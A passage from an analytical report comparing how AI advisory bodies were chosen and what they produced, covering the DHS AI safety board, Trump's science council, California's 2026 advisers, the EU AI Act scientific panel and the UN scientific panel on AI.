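Other critics objected to the choice of companies. Goldman found no significant representative of open-source AI, whose developers let others use and modify their models. Meta, Hugging Face and Databricks were all missing, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, posted, "We were snubbed". The Stack also noted the absence of the Allen Institute, a research organisation that argues for more open AI research. Developers of closed models could gain commercially from rules that made open models harder to release,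 so the board's developers shared an interest on this question and had no obvious opponent. Excluding social media companies does not justify that gap, because neither Hugging Face nor the Allen Institute is one.

The department had itself used an open model to summarise law enforcement reports in a 2024 trial. It concluded that open models gave it the flexibility to experiment.

HITB's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* also raised the possibility that members would not agree on what they were guarding against, since "AI" covers so many kinds of software. A chip designer and a civil rights lawyer could easily have different dangers in mind. Wiley, the civil rights leader, warned about hate speech online in her statement on joining, while Krishna of IBM wrote about analysing cyber threats.

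After the first meeting, in May 2024, Mayorkas said this breadth had been useful. He told a conference the next day that members had described the effects of AI on civil rights and civil liberties as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*. If he was right, the civil rights members had at least got the board to discuss their subject. But Mayorkas chaired the board and had chosen its members, and he did not identify who had spoken. His remark does not show whether Altman and Nadella agreed or only listened while Wiley and Hewitt made the case.

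### The framework of November 2024

The board's main product was the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which the department published in November 2024. According to the Homeland Security Digital Library's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, the department developed it because the board found that everyone in the supply chain needed clear guidance. The framework is voluntary and covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and faults in how people design or install those systems.

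Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) sets out what it recommends to each of five groups:

- **Cloud and computing providers** should vet their suppliers, control access to their systems, protect their data centres, watch for unusual activity and provide a way to report it.
- **AI developers** should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, test for bias and other failures, protect privacy, and support independent assessment of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure.
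- **Infrastructure owners and operators** should maintain strong cybersecurity, protect customers' data, be open about where they use AI, monitor how it performs and share the results with developers.
- **Civil society**, including universities and consumer advocates, should help write standards, research ways of testing AI, and inform the values and safeguards behind it.
- **Public bodies** should use AI to improve services, fund research on safety, and advance safety standards through laws and regulation.

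These groups closely match the board's membership. Amazon Web Services belongs in the first, OpenAI in the second, Delta in the third, Wiley's organisation in the fourth and the state of Maryland in the last. The match may reflect the members' influence, but an official drafting the document alone could have chosen similar groups, because they follow the path of an AI system from the data centre to the public.

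Industry's influence is easier to establish, since Mayorkas volunteered that companies were "intensely engaged" in the drafting and "very, very helpful" in making the guidelines practical, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. The result is roughly what The Stack had predicted. Security Today's summary includes no recommendation that operators keep AI out of a particular job. Airline routing was an obvious candidate, since The Stack's report on the board's launch had contrasted an airline that put AI in charge of routing with one that used it to spot maintenance problems.

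The framework's voluntary form also suited the companies, though they may not have caused it, since the board could only advise. Biden's order planned for agencies to make some AI security guidelines compulsory for infrastructure operators, but it assigned that job to White House officials on a separate timetable. The board could still recommend compulsory rules, and the framework mentions a role for regulation in general terms, but it let companies decide whether to adopt its own recommendations.

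The text also addresses the concerns of the civil rights members. Developers are to test for bias, and public bodies "should not fund discriminatory technologies". This is consistent with Mayorkas's account of the first meeting. But Biden's order had already made civil rights one of its eight guiding principles, so the department might have included such passages whoever sat on the board. Separating the members' influence from the president's would require drafts and minutes, which the department did not have to publish because the board was exempt from FACA.

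Mayorkas said all 23 members supported the framework. The launch list had 22 names, and the count of 23 may include Mayorkas himself, who was a non-voting member under the founding notice. Agreement among oil and software executives and civil rights lawyers gave the document some authority. It also suggests that the framework required nothing that any of them found unacceptable.

Unanimity mattered because Mayorkas expected the members to apply the guidelines in their own organisations and persuade others to do the same. The members' support was a promise to act, but the framework had no means of enforcing it.

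### Dismissal and closure

The board's future was in doubt when the framework came out, because Donald Trump had won the presidential election and said he would repeal Biden's order. Mayorkas said he hoped the board would continue.

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. In a memorandum seen by Reuters, he gave the reasons as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first. The AI board's members had served less than nine months of their two-year terms. They served at the Secretary's pleasure, so Huffman did not have to show that any of them had done wrong.

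In a letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), its senior Democrat, Gary Peters, called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted". He accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers, but objected that the department had no qualified replacements ready. He asked the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or quickly appoint others. Peters's strongest legal point concerned committees that Congress had required by statute, which did not include the AI board. His list of active committees gives Biden's executive order as the board's only authority.

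The board existed for about six weeks without its appointed members before Noem abolished it and seven other advisory groups, effective 7 March 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites a Trump order on removing unnecessary parts of the federal bureaucracy and gives no reason specific to AI. According to an official statement in *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025), the eight committees had fulfilled their purpose. That is debatable for the AI board, which was supposed to meet every quarter and keep the department informed of new threats.

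Neither Huffman nor Noem publicly objected to how Mayorkas had chosen the members. The memorandum that removed Altman and Wiley also removed the Coast Guard's advisers on Great Lakes shipping, so the board's end is weak evidence of whether he had chosen the right people.

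## Two American groups of 2026: the president's council and California's advisers

Three days after the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its AI board, President Donald Trump set up the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a broader advisory body. In October 2026 a White House task force decided to ask the council for a report on the risks of AI. A few weeks earlier, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had named four experts to advise his state on controlling the most advanced models. Both groups can only advise, but Trump's appointees were nearly all business leaders, while Newsom's were mostly professors.

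### What the president's order required

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 founding the council, printed in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), allows up to 24 members. The president's assistant for science and technology and his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency hold two of the seats and co-chair the council. The president appoints the rest from outside the federal government, and they are to be "distinguished individuals and representatives" with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation".

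These terms give the president almost complete freedom in choosing members. The order sets no minimum qualification, reserves no seats for researchers and does not mention AI safety. Its preamble is about competition and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also criticizes dogmas that put group identity above individual achievement, so "diverse perspectives" probably refers to members' opinions and fields rather than their sex or race.

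The order's phrase "individuals and representatives" does not specify which appointees would sit in a personal capacity and which as representatives, so it is unclear whose finances officials would review. The order also has no conflict-of-interest rule, although other federal law may supply one. Members receive travel expenses but no pay.

The council was due to expire after two years, in January 2027, unless the president extended it. According to the notes on the order in the Federal Register (2025), a second order continued it in September 2025.

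### Thirteen appointments

When Trump created the council, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promised "leading American scientists and technologists from industry, academia, and government". He appointed the first 13 outside members fourteen months later, on 25 March 2026. The table sorts them by the jobs listed in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026). Some fit more than one row.

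| Main background | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Current company heads | 7 | Michael Dell (Dell Technologies), Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Larry Ellison (Oracle), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems), Lisa Su (AMD), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
| Company founders and former heads | 3 | Sergey Brin (Google), Safra Catz (Oracle), Fred Ehrsam (Coinbase) |
| Investors | 2 | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), David Friedberg |
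| Working scientists | 1 | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) |

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) gives a general reason for the choices, which is that the council unites "the Nation's foremost luminaries in science and technology". This claim about standing would fit hundreds of people, and it does not explain why one chief executive got a seat and another did not.

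Timmer (2026), in *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists*, saw the list as consistent with the administration's hostility toward science. The title goes a little too far, since Martinis is a physicist and some of the executives have scientific training, such as Su, who has a doctorate in electrical engineering. But Martinis is the only one of the 13 whose main job is research. The American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) quotes the order's wording on diverse perspectives. That wording names four fields, including education, and Martinis's professorship is the only listed job in education.

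Trump did not simply pick the companies with the most advanced AI. Goldman noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and every Microsoft executive were missing. No one from Anthropic was on the council either. Of the six developers in the Frontier Model Forum, only Google and Meta have a founder or chief executive on the council. Goldman reported no official explanation for the absences. Musk had led the administration's Department of Government Efficiency, so a lack of contact with the White House can't explain his absence.

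Technical readiness does not explain the council's membership either. Nvidia's chips are in routine use around the world, while Commonwealth Fusion Systems is developing fusion power, which no company yet sells. Their chief executives sit on the council on equal terms.

Huang and Su served on both the new council and the homeland security board of 2024. Zuckerberg's company was left off that board because its business was social media. His seat on the new council shows how much such exclusions depend on who chooses the members.

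### A report on AI risk

The request for a report came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that takes its name from the administration's term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, the task force adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report from the council, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is to evaluate risk in three areas:

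- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability"

The charter gave the task force 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, based on a White House account given to Bloomberg, that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. The council's findings will therefore go to officials who, at least at that stage, had not begun to consider compulsory measures.

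The members know most about the first area. Ellison, Catz and Dell have run companies that supply computing equipment and software to large organisations. Huang and Su run chip companies, and DeWitte and Mumgaard work in energy. But they know infrastructure mainly as suppliers. None of the 13 has a listed job defending a network against attack, or running a hospital, bank or water system that would have to cope with one.

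The gap is wider on biosecurity, where no member has a listed job in biology, medicine or public health. An investor may have learned a good deal about biotechnology by funding companies, but estimating whether a chatbot would help someone make a dangerous virus requires people who know which laboratory steps are hard.

The members have both the most access and the most to lose in the third area. Zuckerberg can question the engineers who build Meta's models, and Brin has close ties to those at Google. But a report on accountability must cover what a developer should owe the public when its model causes harm, and the answer could cost both companies money. The council has no independent AI safety researcher to argue the other side.

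These mismatches are more a fault of the commission than of the appointments. Trump chose the 13 members under an order concerned with American leadership, seven months before the task force settled on its three subjects. The task force could have gone to a body with the relevant specialists. The National Academies, for example, had already produced a report on AI in biotechnology and a rapid expert consultation on AI and cybersecurity, both described in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026).

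The council can use that work. Its founding order also lets it create technical advisory groups and directs it to seek information from universities, national laboratories and non-profit organisations. If it appoints a group of virologists and security researchers, it will matter less that the 13 include none, although the 13 will still decide what to keep from the group's draft.

Neither the report nor any further appointments had been made public by early December 2026. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), dated 26 October, still refers to Trump's "first members".

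### California's four advisers

Newsom's group had a narrower job. On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher AI law, he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reports. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to examine whether at least four ideas were technically feasible and likely to work:

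- requiring the largest developers to let independent verifiers work inside their laboratories and carry out regular audits
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file
- requiring an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch", for the most advanced models, which a verifier would keep testing
- widening the list of incidents that developers must report, to include cases in which they lose control of a model

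The order required the agency to develop its recommendations in consultation with "national experts" but set no further criteria for them. For the verifiers, the organisations that would inspect AI laboratories for California, the agency must publish application requirements and selection criteria by 1 May 2027.

Newsom named his four advisers five days after signing the order, which left no time for a meaningful open call. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) describes them as follows.

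| Adviser | Current work | Earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Goldman | Board member, Center for Shared AI Prosperity | Early product leader at Google and Twitter; first White House chief digital officer |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor at Johns Hopkins University, working on AI alignment and on legal and technical ways to regulate AI; faculty member, Vector Institute | None given |
| Alondra Nelson | Professor at the Institute for Advanced Study; director of its Science, Technology, and Social Values Lab | Acting director of the White House science office |
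| Rob Reich | Professor at Stanford University, working on the governance of new science and technology | Senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute |

Newsom said that he was bringing together "experts from across disciplines", and their backgrounds do vary. Nelson is a sociologist, Reich a political philosopher and Hadfield a scholar of law and economics, while Jason Goldman has worked on consumer products. But all four now work on how society should govern technology, and none has a listed job building or testing advanced models.

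That matters because the order asked about technical feasibility. A developer may run many copies of a model in several data centres, and customers may have their own copies of a model whose files are public. Somebody has to know whether a shutoff would reach every copy, how long it would take and what else would stop working. The state said the advisers would "engage with leading technical researchers working on AI safety". The announcement did not name those researchers. The group would consult them, but they would not be members.

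### The recommendations of November 2026

California published its report on 18 November, eight weeks after Newsom named the group. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The cap was not among the four ideas in Newsom's order, so the report went beyond his list.

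It is hard to tell who wrote the recommendations. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, writes that the panel of experts drew them up. The governor's office says the Government Operations Agency developed the report after consulting the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. By that account, the advisers may have written much of the report or only commented on drafts, so it is a poor guide to what a group of scholars would have recommended on its own.

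The proposals still need legislation. They won support from safety advocates, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The state's earlier group

California had already tried a more technical mix. In autumn 2024, when he vetoed the earlier bill, Newsom formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose members CalMatters called academic luminaries. Its leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had served on the homeland security board; and the jurist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later joined Anthropic's trust. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and Singer, 2025) lists the computer scientists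 Percy Liang and Dawn Song among the senior advisers.

The earlier group also took longer and showed its work to more people. It released a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the draft's reviewers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and several law professors. Hadfield also reviewed the draft, which links the 2026 group to the earlier work.

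Newsom's 2026 order credits that report as a basis for Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on the safety of advanced models. This is better evidence of influence than most advisory boards can offer, but it reveals little about the value of computer scientists in particular. The group also included lawyers and policy scholars, and Newsom, who had just vetoed one bill, had his own reasons to want another.

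### Executives and scholars

The best argument for Trump's choice is the usual one for seating executives, that they know the systems and can act on advice. Huang knows who is buying chips and how many, and Zuckerberg can tell Meta to adopt a new safety test without waiting for Congress. Rivalry between the members might also produce some useful criticism, since Meta competes with Google, and Nvidia with AMD. But it is unlikely to help where their interests align. Both chipmakers, for example, gain when AI developers expand.

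Newsom's advisers have less at stake. None has a listed job at an AI developer or a chipmaker, so an emergency shutdown would not cost their employers any sales. Nelson said she looked forward to bringing "the perspective of independent research". But the announcement did not cover the advisers' shareholdings, consulting fees or research grants.

An adviser can also be independent of industry but not of the governor. In the announcement of their appointment, all four advisers praised his order or the effort behind it, and Nelson said it "asks exactly the right questions". Three had held federal posts under Democratic presidents. Newsom, whom Johnson describes as widely expected to run for president, used the appointments and the final report to attack Trump. An adviser who thought a kill switch was unworkable, or that the state should leave AI to Congress, would have been a useful addition.

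Trump's council is the easier of the two to correct. It has 13 outside members and two chairs, which leaves room for up to nine more people, such as a biosecurity specialist and a few independent safety researchers. The White House made a similar change in his first term, when it added two academics to an earlier council that business figures dominated (Brugger, 2019, *Trump adds academics to industry-stacked science panel*). California has finished its consultation, but its agency must still write the criteria for verifiers by May, and it will need engineers to explain what a competent inspection involves.

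## The European Union's scientific panel and its written criteria

The European Commission, the EU's executive, took more than 19 months from the first draft of its selection rules to choose a panel of 60, whereas Newsom chose his advisers within days. The panel exists under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission stated in advance who could apply, what expertise it wanted and how many members each country could have, but it was much less exact about how it would choose among eligible applicants.

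### From the Act to the regulation

Article 68 of the Act requires the Commission to choose members for their "up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in the field of AI" (Springlex, *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts*). Candidates must also be independent of AI providers, which are broadly the companies and public bodies that develop AI systems or models and release them under their own names. The article also bars members from taking instructions from anyone and requires each of them to publicly declare their interests.

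The Act left the details to the Commission, which published draft rules on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, in March 2025.

The regulation covers more kinds of expertise than the Act does. It adds "sociotechnical" knowledge, which concerns how AI systems and the people around them affect each other, and knowledge of AI's impacts. It also lists "applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate". A lawyer who studies discrimination by hiring software could therefore qualify without having trained a model.

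Some commenters wanted a more technical text. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed listing specific fields, such as machine-learning architectures, model testing and cybersecurity, with particular attention to depth of technical expertise. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, thought a list would attract better candidates. The last of its five items combined rights, ethics, social science and applied sectors. The Commission kept the regulation's wording broad, but three months later it included a mostly technical list in its call for applications.

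### What applicants had to show

The call ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, as the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) announced. The full text, the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), sets three conditions of eligibility:

- a relevant PhD, or experience that counts as its equivalent
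- a professional record with "proven scientific impact", either in AI research or in studying AI's effects
- independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models

Applicants also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas.

| Area | Some of the call's examples |
|---|---|
| Evaluating models' capabilities, tendencies and impacts | Benchmarks, adversarial testing, fundamental rights assessments, economic analysis |
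| Risk assessment methods | Identifying and modelling risks, making a structured case that a system is safe |
| Technical risk mitigations and best practices | Safety training, filters, watermarks, internal audits, responses to incidents |
| Misuse and deployment risks | Chemical, biological and nuclear risks, manipulation, loss of control, discrimination, risks to fundamental rights |
| Cyber offence | Finding security flaws, autonomous attacks, attacks on critical infrastructure |
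| Providers' own cybersecurity | Theft or leaks of a model's files |
| Emergent risks | Deceptive behaviour, self-replication, models that improve themselves |
| Measuring computing power | Checking companies' claims about how much they used in training |

The call gives fundamental rights less weight than the regulation does. It repeats the regulation's sentence on expertise almost word for word, but leaves out the phrase about applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. It mentions rights only as examples within two of the eight areas, one of which also includes biological weapons and loss of control. A rights specialist could still apply, since expertise in one area was enough, but the call did not require the Commission to appoint one.

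The Commission explained its emphasis by saying that the Act's rules on general-purpose models were about to take effect and that it wanted people who could help enforce them. That may also explain why applied sectors disappeared. A doctor who knows how diagnostic software fails would have had no obvious area to apply under, unless the software ran on a general-purpose model.

Although the list is technical, the call does not test technical maturity. It sets no readiness level, does not rate an applicant's employer and does not require experience of building a product. The "proven scientific impact" criterion suits researchers, who can point to their publications. An engineer who had spent ten years making systems reliable but had published little would have found it harder to meet, and one who still worked for an AI provider could not apply. Excluding providers' employees made the panel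 more independent, but it also ruled out the people with the most recent experience of building advanced models.

The call does not define "proven scientific impact", assign points to any of the criteria or rank the eight areas. Applicants could work out whether they were eligible, but not what would make one eligible person better than another.

### Alerts and independence

Independence matters more on this panel than on most advisory boards, because its members can start a formal process against a company's model. They can send the AI Office a warning, called a qualified alert, if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". An alert requires a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members.

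According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert from the panel allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes. The Commission may also designate the model as a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks but can close it without acting, so the panel remains an advisory board.

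With the support of a third of the panel (20 people), the member in charge of a task can also ask the AI Office to have the Commission obtain documents from a developer. If the Office agrees, it shows the documents only to that member and the colleagues assigned to the task.

A member who worked for the developer in question would have a reason to oppose an alert, while one who worked for a competitor would have a reason to support it and might also get to read the developer's confidential files.

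The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, warned in a 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, that companies could successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. The letter cites a pharmaceuticals case from March of that year as evidence. A single badly chosen member could therefore give a developer grounds to challenge a well-founded decision.

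The Commission narrowed its conflict-of-interest rule between the draft and the final regulation. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes the draft as barring experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider. The final regulation bars employment by a provider, or a contract with one, that could affect a member's independence. The call excludes all employees and contractors of a provider, whether or not their independence could be affected, both when they apply and throughout the term. Neither the regulation nor the call bans owning a provider's shares outright.

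Applicants had to report shares in a declaration of interests instead. The form covers organisations with an interest in the panel's field and looks back five years for most kinds of tie:

- jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and legal work
- a part in an organisation's decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory board
- research funding, including money that went to the applicant's institution
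- expert testimony, and posts in which the applicant represented an interest or defended an opinion

On the form, applicants have to declare only the shares and intellectual property they currently hold, and they can leave out small investments. The form also covers the interests of a spouse, children and parents. Someone who left an AI company the week before applying would pass the employment rule but would have to declare the job.

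Commission officials decide whether an applicant's declared interest amounts to a conflict of interest. If it does, they can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

ICCL thought this too lenient and wanted any conflict to make a candidate ineligible. Its letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL was especially worried about universities, where AI companies have funded a lot of research. But the letter also quotes another American official's view that truly neutral academic experts are increasingly rare, which is in tension with its assurance that the Commission would easily find enough of them. As a fallback, ICCL proposed putting experts with conflicts on a separate advisory forum.

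Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament but was writing in his own name, was more relaxed about ties to industry. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) observed that the best researchers often receive grants from companies, test their models under contract or work with them on policy. He found this acceptable if a decent number of members had no such ties and the group as a whole was impartial. Members' leanings can balance out when the group debates, but less well when only three members handle a company's confidential documents.

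The Commission's approach lies between the two. Applicants are ineligible if they have a current contract to test a provider's models, but they only have to declare a past one. How strict this is in practice depends on the officials who review the declarations. The Commission publishes members' biographies and declarations, but the regulation does not require it to publish the officials' assessments or any restrictions they impose, and a reader cannot tell from a declared grant whether its recipient has to sit out a vote.

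### Sixty seats and thirty countries

The regulation also sets nationality quotas for the panel's 60 seats. At least four-fifths of the members, or 48 people, must be nationals of the 27 EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area. That leaves at most 12 seats for the rest of the world. Each of the 30 countries gets at least one seat if it has a qualified applicant, and none may have more than three.

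The table compares these rules with the European Commission's list of members.

| Rule | Limit | Panel appointed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the quota with at least one member | 30, if each has a qualified applicant | 29 (all but Liechtenstein) |
| Members from those countries | At least 48 | 49 |
| Members from elsewhere | At most 12 | 11 |
| Members from any one country in the quota | At most 3 | 3 each from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden |

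The other 11 are two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one national each of Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. One of the Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report.

Zenner blamed the quota on national governments, which had to approve the regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus each had an expert ready to deal with the most advanced AI, and he wanted the Commission to look for the best people in the world instead. He pointed out that the Commission could make exceptions to the quota, because a country is guaranteed a seat only if the panel can still cover the necessary fields. The Future of Life Institute agreed that such expertise was scarce, but supported a seat for every country to ensure fair representation. The list includes 29 of the 30 countries, so the Commission can have used the exception at most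 once.

The quota was less restrictive than it looks because it depends on nationality, not workplace, so the Commission could fill national seats with people who had gone abroad to work at leading institutions. Mantas Mazeika is Lithuanian but works for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). Three members, listed by the Commission as Irish, Italian and Spanish, belong to the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the university.

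For the same reason, a panel with many nationalities may draw on fewer institutions than its list suggests. Two more members, from Austria and Finland, used to belong to the Cambridge centre. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in Germany, announced the selection of three more, who are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese. Eight of the 60 members have a connection with one of these two research centres. Colleagues often share methods and assumptions, though this is no reason to doubt the members' ability. The regulation does not limit how many members may come from one institution.

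The Commission must also balance the genders as far as possible. It must prefer the candidate whose gender has fewer members on the panel, but only when choosing between two equally qualified candidates. The Commission has not defined what counts as equally qualified, and the rule's effect depends on that definition. The rule could decide many seats if officials sorted applicants into a few broad grades, but ties would be rare if they scored applicants to a decimal point.

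Qualified applicants who are not selected go on a reserve list, which lasts for the panel's two-year term. When the Commission dismisses a member or one resigns, it appoints a replacement from the list or, where necessary, makes a new call for applications. It tries to preserve the mix of expertise, countries and genders. The Future of Life Institute wanted a new call every time, because good people may have become available or gained experience since the last one. But this would be slow, since the first selection took more than eight months after applications closed, about a third of a member's term.

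### The members of 2026

The Commission named the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. The University of Hamburg (2026), where panel member Judith Simon is a professor, reports that more than 1,000 people applied, which would mean fewer than 6% were chosen. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the members have experience in "frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact".

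Most of the panel's members work in universities. The others work for civil society groups, independent research organisations or bodies linked to the public sector. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, reports that ten of the panel's members, or one in six, belong to it. The Commission's public list gives members' names and nationalities but doesn't break them down by field, and their biographies are in a separate document. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation.

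Companies have no seats on the panel, but they do on the advisory forum, which the European Commission appointed on the same day. The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. It accepted roughly one in four, making the forum far less selective than the panel. Keeping the two bodies separate avoids a weakness of the American homeland security board, where experts and interested companies sat together. An AI developer can put its case to the Commission through the forum without getting a vote on alerts about its own models.

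The separation has a drawback for fundamental rights. The EU's rights agency has a permanent role in the forum, but only the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert. An alert about a discriminatory model therefore depends on people the Commission chose through a call that gave little space to rights.

### Delay and first work

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, because it would not have full powers to investigate developers for another year. The Commission appointed the members ten months into that year, so until then there was no panel to issue alerts.

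The open call caused some of the delay, since applicants had three months to respond and officials then had many applications to read. But the Commission also took a year from the Act's adoption to issue the call. It could have started earlier without making the selection less careful.

The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to Zenner or explained the late start. The delay was part of a wider pattern, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. The Commission's response to the earlier critics can be seen in the changes between the draft regulation and the final text. The draft required more than a simple majority for an alert, which the Future of Life Institute called "an unnecessarily high bar", and the final text lowered that threshold. ICCL had complained that the AI Office faced no deadlines,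 and the final text gives it two weeks to process a request. But the Commission kept the references to trade secrets, which ICCL had wanted removed because it feared they would keep information from the panel.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every containment breach by a model, any effects on the EU and the changes they had made as a result. Specialists in model evaluation are well placed to draft such questions, though the Commission does not identify which questions came from the panel.

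The members met in person for the first time on 23 November and discussed five areas for their initial work: model evaluations; cyber risk; loss of control; chemical, biological and nuclear risks; and manipulation together with "socio-technical risks". Discrimination and other rights questions presumably come under the last area.

The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert. Members may prepare one on their own initiative, but they would do so unpaid, because under the regulation they are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

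## The United Nations panel and the international safety report

Like the EU, the United Nations chose its AI advisers through an open call, but it accepted employees of AI companies, and governments voted on the result. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside military use. The General Assembly, where every UN member state has a vote, created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The panel can advise but cannot set rules. It reports each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that also has no regulatory powers.

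### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Candidates filled in a form and emailed a CV of no more than three pages. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* offered an unpaid three-year post in a personal capacity and asked for "outstanding expertise in AI and related fields". These fields included machine learning, robotics, the use of AI in farming and medicine, and the study of AI's ethics, its economic effects and the law around it.

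Besides expertise, the UN wanted an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and genders. It promised to take account of candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development", including developing countries, and to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. It would choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation, and it barred its own employees. A low level of technological development in a candidate's country was no disadvantage, and the call included no test of the candidate's own technology or their employer's processes.

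More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so about one in 65 got a seat, compared with roughly one in 17 for the EU panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The UN says the reviewers assessed every candidate's expertise and that balance was a factor in choosing the final 40. Secretary-General António Guterres then submitted a single list to the General Assembly.

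Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, called the review independent. But the three reviewing bodies also supply staff to the panel's secretariat, so they have a continuing role in its work. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, although the UN says it does not direct the panel's scientific work.

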